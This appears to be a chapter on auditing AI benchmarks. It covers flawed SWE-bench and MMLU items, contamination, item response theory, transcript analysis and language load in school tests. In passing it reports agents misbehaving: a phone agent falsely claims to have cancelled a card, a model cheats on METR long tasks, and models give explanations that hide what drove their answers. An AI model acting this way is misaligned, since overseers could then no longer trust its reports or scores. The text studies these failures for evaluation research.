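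Checking whether someone has understood a task can also help them understand it. In 2015 David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz gave people Oppenheimer's sports question either before or after the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. People who got the sports question first did better on the test, apparently because it had made them wary of tricks. Something similar can happen with models. A tester who had made Claude restate Jo's car wash question only to check its understanding would have missed most of the failures, because restating the question would have prevented them.

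Checking whether a task was understood can also teach the task. Testers can avoid this more easily with a model than with a person, because they can put the check and the task in separate conversations and nothing carries over. But the model may read the instruction correctly in one conversation and misread it in the other, especially if its answers vary from run to run. Putting the check after the task in the same conversation also avoids teaching, but the model may then describe the task to fit the answer it just gave. Testers can also run the task with and without a check before it. If the scores are about the same, the check probably isn't teaching anything, and they can use the version that has a check for every task.

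## Expert audits of benchmark questions

A comprehension check can show that a model misread a sound task. To find a fault in the task itself, someone who knows the subject has to check the question, the answer key and the grading program. Some of the most detailed such audits cover coding benchmarks, which grade a model's code with tests the model can't see.

### How hidden tests grade a program

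SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. For each task, somebody reported a problem with an open-source Python project, and a developer fixed it and wrote tests to confirm the fix. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The other passes before and after the fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model's code has to pass every test in both sets.

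Developers write such tests to check their own fix, and a different fix that works just as well may fail them. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that the library ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they are missing something. A model might reasonably make the setting work. But the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the model never sees.

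OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review in which 93 developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers independently rating each task. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

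An objection from any one of the three reviewers was enough to exclude a task, so the 68.3% exclusion rate probably overstates the share of tasks that were broken. If each reviewer independently objected to one sound task in ten, the rule would exclude 27% of the sound tasks. The scores also suggest that some excluded tasks could be solved. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified with the same supporting software. If it solved 33.2% of all the tasks that passed review, those tasks contributed about 10.5 of the 16 percentage points, and it must have solved about 8% of the excluded tasks to make up the rest.

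Verified also contains fewer long tasks than the original, which could have raised the score by itself. To check this, OpenAI compared tasks that the reviewers expected to take about the same time. Scores rose within those groups too, so the increase did not come only from selecting easier tasks.

### Why a strong model kept failing

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reexamined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), even though all of these had passed the earlier review.

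In 49 of the tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the solution. One of these tasks, pylint-4551, involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers write in their code. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the task description never mentions it. If a model gives the function another name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams.

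In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One of these tasks, sympy-18199, involves a mathematics library's function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, where both sides must leave the same remainder when divided by p. The only problem given in the task description is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's change fixed this and two other reported problems, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the first problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven flawed tasks had other faults.

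The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, so a model that solved every other task, and passed none of these by luck or from memory, would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. By this calculation, the flawed tasks accounted for 16.4 of the 19.1 percentage points between that score and 100%.

The 59.4% rate can't be extrapolated to all 500 tasks, because the engineers examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are a common cause of such failures. The other 362 tasks may have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that bad solutions pass. An audit of failures would miss these tasks because the model appears to have solved them.

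### Passing tasks that should be impossible

The ceiling of 83.6% is also correct only if no model passes a flawed task, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its hidden tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that an option with this name was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which was in Django's release notes. A programmer who knows Django well might remember this today, but couldn't have when the bug was reported, because the option didn't exist yet.

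Those 31 passes add 6.2 points to the score, so a model can get the same score while failing more of the other tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% by passing 400 of the 500 tasks. If all 400 are among the 418 tasks with no known fault, it failed 18 of those. If 31 of its passes were on flawed tasks, it passed 369 of the 418 and failed 49, almost three times as many.

Passing an impossible task is good evidence of contamination, because a model can't infer from coding skill alone which name a hidden test will use. But the strength of that evidence depends on whether the task was correctly judged impossible. A model might guess a name that follows the project's usual conventions, and the `edit_only` case shows where the information came from for only one of the 31.

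OpenAI therefore also tested directly for memorization. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall details. All three had memorized parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less memorization.

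### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, and its makers added lists of requirements (discussed in a later section) to supply details missing from the task descriptions. The highest pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark.

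An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This method found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken.

Many of the faults were the same as in Verified, but reviewers also found misleading descriptions and tests that were too weak. Suppose a task asks for a form that accepts both European and American dates, but the tests include only European ones. A model that ignores American dates would pass. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks covers narrow and wide tests, which fail capable agents, and weak tests, which pass agents that haven't done the task.

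If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so some of those must have been broken. The table gives the smallest possible number of broken tasks passed, which assumes that the model passed every task that wasn't broken.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
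|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that weak tests can't explain | 26 | 36 |

The real numbers are probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of the 531 sound tasks, it also passed about 109 of the 200 broken ones. A model can therefore score higher than 100% minus the percentage of broken tasks.

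Weak tests can explain some of the passes on broken tasks, but not all of them, as the last row shows. In the other cases, the model may have remembered the original fix, made a lucky guess, or passed a task that the reviewers were wrong to call broken. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence of memorization on this benchmark.

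Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it had judged broken. With those labels, anyone with a model's results could calculate its score on the sound tasks instead of estimating a minimum. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include a record of its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset. That seems like a modest request, since companies choose software based on these numbers.

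The two groups of reviewers also disagreed about the kinds of fault. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. When the agents assigned a task to a category of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. Including some of the 445 unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called an ordinary task broken and how many faults the filter had missed.

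### Wrong answers in the key

Multiple-choice questions are simpler to grade than coding tasks, but their answer keys can still be wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts assessed whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key matched it. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

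The errors are unevenly distributed across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and many of these were simple questions with the wrong answer in the key. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Some chemistry questions lost an answer option when a program copied them from their source. The law questions are based on American law but don't specify the jurisdiction.

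Gema and colleagues report that removing faulty questions changed the models' rankings. Their most striking example is Llama 3.1 405B, which went from 16th to first in virology. That comparison overstates the change, because the model was 16th among all the models on a public leaderboard, while the new ranking included only ten models. Among those ten, it had been eighth. Removing 57 questions left only 43, and four models tied for first place with 93%. The models in fifth place had 91%, or one fewer correct answer. The audit shows that the original virology scores were unreliable, but the cleaned set is too small to show which model knows more virology.

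Their table also shows that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the questions about human sexuality but 43% on the sound ones. Faulty questions can't explain this drop, because the auditors would have had to remove more than four fifths of the questions and keep nearly all the ones GPT-4 got wrong. Something else must have changed between the two runs, perhaps a content filter that blocked some answers.

In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the wrong answers. That could be true of the logic questions, many of which have incorrect answer keys. It is less convincing for law. The auditors counted a law question as faulty if it didn't specify American law, but its answer key may still be correct, and a model can easily guess which country's law applies.

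### Old tests with most of the errors removed

A few percent of bad questions matter most when models are close to a perfect score. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks that developers had mostly stopped using because models scored so well. They gave each question to several strong models and inspected it by hand if any model got it wrong. Out of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. In one removed problem, a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end, with no explanation.

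For most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from bad questions or answer keys. But the cleaned versions, which Vendrow and colleagues call "platinum" benchmarks, also revealed real mistakes that people had dismissed as noise. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what got full of ink, most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

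Those models are old, but newer ones still make occasional mistakes of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four. The best five answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but on average they were consistently right on all four questions in only 85.8% of groups. Most of the remaining errors involved reading pictures.

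The method behind the platinum benchmarks misses a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key. This can happen when models and question writers interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way, so Vendrow and colleagues treat their error counts as minimums. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and looked for the clearest cases, where models agreed with each other but not with the key. The key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions. Those 63 are 1.2% of the questions tested, far below Gema and colleagues' 6.49%, but a search for disagreement with the key won't find most unclear questions.

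### Harder exams

Errors are harder to find when few people can answer the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very difficult questions in many academic fields, and its makers then invited the public to report mistakes. In April 2025, Scale AI announced on its leaderboard page for the exam that the makers had removed the errors people had correctly reported and settled on a final 2,500 questions.

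Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, later checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In *HLE-Verified*, they accepted 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the nearly three quarters that they didn't accept as they were may have been correct, because the reviewers accepted a question only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and they tended to classify doubtful questions as uncertain in fields where correctness is hard to establish.

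Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they made up roughly a sixth to a third of the set.

But the gain may be partly circular. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several models to help decide which questions to accept, and used models again to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a question was still more likely to get attention if models disagreed with its key, and a new key that matches the models' answers will raise their scores. A fairer test would use models that were not involved in the audit and are unlike those that were.

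The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in its index of model intelligence. Scores on HLE-Diamond should be easier to interpret, but SWE-bench Verified was also a refined set, and 82 of its 500 tasks turned out to be flawed.

Models are now good enough to find errors that expert authors missed. FrontierMath contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, some at research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 by June.

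### Finding suspicious questions from the scores

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, too many for experts to review in full. Auditors can use the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to choose which questions to check. On a sound question, strong models should succeed more often than weak ones. If three of five weak models match the answer key on a question and all five strong models fail to, the key may be wrong.

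In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured how well the results on each question agreed with the results on the others. They picked the 50 most suspicious questions by this measure in each of nine benchmarks and gave them to reviewers, including two doctors for the medical tests. Up to 84% of the 50 questions from a benchmark were faulty.

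Many of these faults were in the grader, so an expert who read only the questions and answers would have missed them. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K problems on one leaderboard and found about 30 faulty, nearly all because of a grading problem rather than a bad question or answer key.

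Truong and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before corrections and second from the top afterwards. Wrong answer keys would probably have lowered all the strong models' scores by about the same amount, so a change this large suggests that the grader marked some of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers wrong because of how they were written.

Item response theory, a set of methods from human testing, describes these patterns with an equation. In the version that Land and Bikel (2026) use in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

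P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The success rate is c for a very weak model and d for an extremely strong one. With four options, c is usually about 0.25, and on a sound question d should be close to 1. With those values and a equal to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, and one three units stronger succeeds 96% of the time. If the answer key is wrong, strong models rarely choose the keyed answer, and d falls toward 0.

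Land and Bikel fitted the equation to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the questions that the second version described better. They used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. But the method flags questions on which strong models give an answer other than the key, so a judge that relies on strong models will tend to agree with it. If a hard question misleads all of these models, the method and the judge could both be wrong.

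The flagged questions can also reveal contamination, much as the impossible coding tasks did. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (one trained to judge other models' answers), agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Knowing the subject better would have lowered that rate, so the model may have seen the answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

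### One question that measures two abilities

A question with a correct answer key can still measure something other than what its benchmark is supposed to measure. *BenchMIRT*, a method the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, is used to find such questions by estimating more than one ability at a time. In a simple version with two abilities, the chance of passing depends on a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b, where a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each ability.

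Suppose a question in a safety benchmark depends only slightly on safety (a₁ = 0.2) and heavily on reasoning (a₂ = 1.5), with b = 0. A cautious model that reasons poorly (safety 2, reasoning −1) passes 25% of the time, while a reckless model that reasons well (safety −1, reasoning 1) passes 79%. Anyone who read these pass rates as safety scores would choose the reckless model as the safer one.

Ai2 applied the method to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. It found two main abilities, corresponding to safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes and is usually counted as a safety benchmark, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what. A model could therefore get a low score because it misunderstood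 the story rather than because it was biased against old people, which would be a case of construct-irrelevant variance.

On WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, models with better reasoning got lower scores, by contrast, because a model scores higher if it refuses to provide the knowledge or doesn't have it. A weak model can therefore look safe just because it lacks the knowledge.

Finding these two abilities isn't surprising, since Ai2 had chosen six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Researchers also have to infer what each ability is from which questions have correlated scores, and a tendency to read questions carefully would probably look much like general reasoning. The method can show that a BBQ score mixes two abilities, but it can't separate models that misread the story from those that understood it and reasoned badly.

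A more general problem with using these methods on AI is that a benchmark often has results from fewer than 100 models, many of which learned from similar data, while tests for people may have thousands of test-takers with varied backgrounds. Truong and colleagues found that their method improved as they added models from different companies, and they recommend using models from at least ten. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also warns that benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. A strange pattern in the results is therefore a good reason to have an expert read the question before deciding whether to delete it.

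### Ambiguity that is part of the job

Experts may disagree about a question even after reading it carefully. Gema and colleagues measured how well their reviewers agreed on which questions were faulty. Agreement was a perfect 1.0 for formal logic, where answers can be proved, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality.

With coding tasks, part of the disagreement is about how much a programmer should be able to work out alone. Bug reports are rarely complete, and developers fill the gaps by reading the surrounding code. Suppose the task is to write a function that loads a user's settings, and the hidden tests call it `load_settings`. If the same file already contains `load_profile`, `load_history` and `load_contacts`, a competent programmer would probably choose that name. If the file has no such pattern, the programmer can only guess, so the task is underspecified even though its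 description is the same.

In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its agents access to each project's code so that they could distinguish unclear tasks from those that only seem unclear to someone who doesn't know the code. The developers who reviewed tasks in 2024 also had time to study the code, but they weren't necessarily experts on those projects and may have marked tasks as unclear that a regular contributor would have understood. Removing every task that a reviewer had doubts about would make a benchmark fairer, but it would no longer test whether a model can work from an ordinary bug report.

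Reviewers who agree that a task is broken have shown only that a correct solution could fail. A model that failed pylint-4551 may have written a good solution but used a function name the tests didn't expect, or it may have both used a different name and drawn the types incorrectly. Someone has to read the model's code to find out which.

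## Reading transcripts to find why a model failed

The software that tests an agent saves a transcript as well as the agent's finished code. The transcript contains the instruction, the model's comments, the commands it sent to its tools, and the results. It often shows where an attempt went wrong, but the reason can be harder to find.

### From transcripts to labels

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe the usual method. Researchers decide what they want to know, collect the runs, and read some passes and some failures. They then define labels, write instructions for a language model to assign them, and compare its labels with a person's before counting anything. In the paper's example, models had done surprisingly badly on hacking exercises, and the transcripts showed that some had refused to take part. Searching for words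 like "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways, so the researchers had a model read each transcript and give it one of four grades, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

The labels have to separate misreading from other causes. *AgentRx* (2026) has one label for agents that misread the user's goal, another for agents that don't follow directions, and others for runs that a safety filter or a broken connection stopped. Rare causes also take many runs to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed multi-agent runs into 26 detailed causes. A sample of 50 runs covered every broad category but missed about a fifth of the detailed causes. Misread tool output was among the slowest to appear.

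Researchers often measure agreement between two labelers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents 14 labels developed from a close reading of 150 runs. Human labelers reached a kappa of 0.88. The model later used to label more than 1,600 runs matched the experts 94% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is high because most labels don't apply to most runs, so a judge that always answered "no" would usually be right.

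### One run from the instruction to the grade

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. One of these, AssistantBench, asks agents to find information on the web. A run by Claude Opus 4 went like this:

1. The benchmark told the agent to return a blank answer if it couldn't find the information.
2. The software that connected the model to a browser told it to return an answer anyway, and to set a separate field to "false" if it hadn't succeeded.
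3. The agent didn't find everything it needed. It set the field to "false" and used the answer to explain what was missing.
4. The grader took the explanation for an answer and marked it wrong.

The full transcript shows that the agent had two conflicting instructions and followed one of them. Someone who saw only the benchmark's instruction and the final answer would call this a misreading, because the instruction was clearly to leave the answer blank. If the conflict had been fixed, the grader would have recorded an abstention instead of a wrong answer, but the run still wouldn't have succeeded because the agent hadn't found the information.

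### How often each cause appears

Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for particular problems in 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, SciCode (writing scientific programs) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). The table gives the percentage of failed runs with each problem, then the percentage of successful runs. A run can have several problems.

| Problem | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
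|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | 67 / 45 | 11 / 0 | 63 / 28 |
| Misused a tool | 32 / 25 | 98 / 100 | 90 / 84 |
| Met an obstacle in the test environment | 56 / 2 | 44 / 28 | 40 / 11 |

The first row counts errors that an agent could make even if it understood the instruction, so it doesn't measure misreading. On AssistantBench, most of these errors came from agents that answered confidently without checking everything the answer depended on, such as whether a bar had wheelchair access. On CORE-Bench, the errors were reports with the wrong field names or data types, and on SciCode, they were final answers that weren't valid, pure Python code.

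Breaking an instruction also explains fewer failures than the first row suggests, because many successful runs broke one too. The CORE-Bench figures are especially odd, since a report with the wrong fields or data types would normally fail. Either the grader was lenient or GPT-5 mislabeled some runs. People checked 49 of the AssistantBench runs that GPT-5 had flagged for breaking an instruction and agreed with 87% of the flags, but they didn't check this label on CORE-Bench. They checked only flagged runs, so nobody knows how many violations GPT-5 missed.

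The large gap for obstacles on AssistantBench comes partly from the definition. GPT-5 was told to flag an obstacle only if the agent never gave a final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. Tool errors, by contrast, were about as common in successes as in failures. Repeated steps, one of Cemri and Pan's failure labels, show a similar pattern. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

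Cemri and Pan's labels come closer to identifying misreading. In 11.8% of the failures they recorded, an agent disobeyed the task's requirements. In 6.8%, it went ahead without asking for clarification, and in 13.2%, its actions didn't match its reasoning. But an agent can disobey a requirement because it misread it, forgot it or couldn't meet it, so 11.8% is not an estimate of misreading either.

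Output format can matter much more in a particular system. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system that had done unusually badly with a small Qwen model and found that format errors caused 53% of its failures on MMLU-Pro and 57% on a math benchmark.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different problem in its own tests. Its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. One model refused to do the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate was therefore weak evidence of whether it could do the exercises it had refused.

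On ten unsolved exercises, three other models often wrote that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided, or asked the user for more. Someone has to compare the instructions with a known solution to find out whether the models were giving up or were right that something was missing. AISI says it is unclear whether fixing the problems it found would have raised the models' scores.

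### Giving each failure exactly one label

Transcript studies rarely identify a lack of skill directly, and readers tend to infer it when nothing else explains a failure. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, come closer by describing how the answers went wrong. They gave three models 285 problems, such as packing boxes and planning routes through mazes. GPT-5.2 then read every attempt that scored below 0.6 and assigned exactly one of five labels:

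- giving up
- solving a different or easier problem
- reasoning at length without producing an answer
- getting the parts right but not making them fit together
- narrowly missing

When the models had no tools, 68% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were labeled as parts that didn't fit together, and 68% of GPT-5.2's were labeled as giving up. At most 32% of either model's failures could therefore be labeled "solving a different problem", the label closest to misreading. For at least one task, the judge had to label answers in an unreadable format as either "giving up" or "solving a different problem", so a format mismatch could count as a misreading.

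In that task, the model has to connect points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle drawn through any triangle's corners. The models scored between 4% and 16% without tools, and between 40% and 64% when they could run code and search the web. They must usually have understood the task, since otherwise they would have computed the wrong thing even with tools. Misreading therefore can't explain most of the failures without tools.

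Giving each failure one label makes the totals easy to compare but hides combined causes. Suppose a model fails 100 runs, 10 only because it misread the task, 40 only because it lacked the skill, 30 for both reasons, and 20 for other reasons. A judge that labels the first error will report 40 misreadings, while one that labels the most serious error may report 10. Rewording the tasks would turn at most 10 of these failures into successes, whichever judge the researchers used.

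### What the model says about its own work

A model's stated reasoning may not be what caused its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for A. Someone reading those transcripts could easily blame a wrong answer on a misunderstanding that appeared in the explanation but didn't cause the answer.

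Agents can also misreport what they did. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests agents that answer phone calls, one agent told a caller that it had canceled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The transcript contained a single request for a card and no cancellation.

The best evidence of misreading in a transcript is probably a wrong restatement of the task near the start, followed by actions that fit it. For example, when a question asks for the cost per person, an agent might write "I need the total cost", add up everyone's expenses and stop. An explanation that the agent gives only after answering is much weaker evidence. A correct restatement doesn't rule out a later misreading, since the model that noticed the infertile rabbits still calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

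### Judges that make the same mistakes

A model judge may misread a task in the same way as the model it is judging. A judge that would also recommend walking to the car wash won't flag that answer as a mistake. Giving the judge the intended solution helps, and Vira and Harris gave theirs a description of each task and the grading program's output. But their judge was a version of GPT-5.2, which was also one of the three models they tested. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favor answers from similar models.

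Using several judges can expose unclear cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges given identical inputs and definitions disagreed about why the same runs had failed. The three judges in Yang and Hou's study gave identical verdicts on 239 of 264 math answers, but Yang and Hou caution that models with similar training data can agree on a wrong verdict.

They therefore recorded some facts that require no judgment, such as whether an output hit the length limit and whether it contained a final answer. Besides the Qwen answers that ran out of space, five of DeepSeek's 300 outputs on the math problems hit the limit before giving an answer. When Yang and Hou reran the DeepSeek models with a limit four times as high, all five attempts reached an answer. Three were right, so not all five failures showed a lack of mathematical skill, but the other two were wrong even with more space.

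### Reading the successes

Most failure studies leave out successful runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), for example, applies Cemri and Pan's labels only to failures. METR's estimates of models' "50% time horizons" show why this matters. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define this horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 2 hours 41 minutes excluding spurious failures, meaning those that slightly more work on the test setup would have prevented. This 24-minute difference is small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. For a slightly later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

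Deciding which successes to count can matter much more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The longer figure was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Even an honest pass may not mean the work was good. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review.

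### Rerunning the task with the misreading fixed

When a transcript suggests that a model misread certain words, a tester can change those words and run the task again. Cemri and Pan tried this with ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. They asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote one that used a fixed list of words, which they counted as a failure. The prompt may have been at fault, since the original Wordle also takes its words from a fixed list. But ChatDev used a fixed list again when they explicitly asked for a game without one, so unclear wording can't be the whole explanation.

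A tester needs more runs to show that a new wording helped, because some failures disappear by chance. Suppose the tester picks 20 failed runs on tasks that the model passes half the time. About 10 will pass on a second attempt even if nothing changes. The tester therefore needs the same baselines as for an altered puzzle, which are reruns of the original wording and runs of a matched paraphrase.

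Starting again is less informative with long tasks, because the agent may take a different path and never reach the point where it went wrong. Kapoor and colleagues describe a better test in which researchers save the run's state at the point of failure, correct the error, and let the agent continue. That would show whether the agent then succeeds or fails later for another reason. They didn't have the computing budget to try it.

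## Language load in school tests and what accommodations do

American schools test many children who are still learning English. Since the 1990s researchers have run dozens of experiments on how much the English in a test lowers these children's scores in other subjects. Many use mathematics questions, because researchers can often reword them without changing the calculation. These are the openings of two eighth-grade questions, before and after simplification. The originals come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of students across the United States.

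| Original | Simplified |
|---|---|
| A certain reference file contains approximately six billion facts. | Mack's company sold six billion hamburgers. |
| If Y represents the number of newspapers that Lee delivers each day... | Lee delivers Y newspapers each day. |

Both versions of the first question then ask how many millions that is. In the second question, the original version asks which of several expressions represents the total for five days, and the simplified version asks how many newspapers Lee delivers in five days, but the answer to both is 5 × Y. A student who can multiply by five may still fail the original by losing track of what Y stands for in a long sentence, and the error will count as a failure in mathematics.

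Abedi, Lord and Plummer (1997), in *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance*, looked for this effect in the national results from 1990 and 1992. Eighth-graders who mainly spoke another language at home scored lower, and home language was more strongly related to scores on longer, more complicated questions. This fits the idea that reading difficulty lowered their scores, but long questions are often harder to solve as well, so only an experiment that changes just the wording can confirm it.

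### Simplifying the English

The best-known experiment is by Jamal Abedi and Carol Lord (2001). In interviews, students usually preferred the simplified questions. Abedi and Lord then gave 1,174 eighth-graders a written test that mixed original and simplified questions. English learners scored lower than fluent students. Scores were slightly higher on the simplified questions, a statistically significant difference. Students in low-level and average math classes gained the most, and English learners and poorer students also gained more than others. Tindal (2025) reports in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* that an earlier round of the same research found no significant difference overall.

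The gains in the weaker math classes have two possible explanations. Those classes may have contained more poor readers, including some who spoke only English, or simplification may have removed some of the mathematics. The original newspaper question requires students to understand a definition of a variable, which is part of learning algebra, while the simplified version puts Y where the number would normally go.

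In *NAEP Math Performance and Test Accommodations*, Abedi, Hofstetter and colleagues (2001) gave 946 eighth-graders a 35-question math test in one of five conditions: the original, simplified English, a glossary, extra time, or a glossary with extra time. English learners scored more than five points below the other students on average. Tindal reports that extra time raised scores by about one point across the whole sample, and that a glossary with extra time raised them by about two. Only simplified English narrowed the gap between English learners and the other students.

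### Accommodations and modifications

Test designers need to know whether a changed test still measures the same thing. The main American guidelines, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, distinguish accommodations from modifications. According to Tindal's summary of the 2014 edition, an accommodation keeps scores comparable with those from the ordinary test, while a modification leaves out part of what the test is meant to measure.

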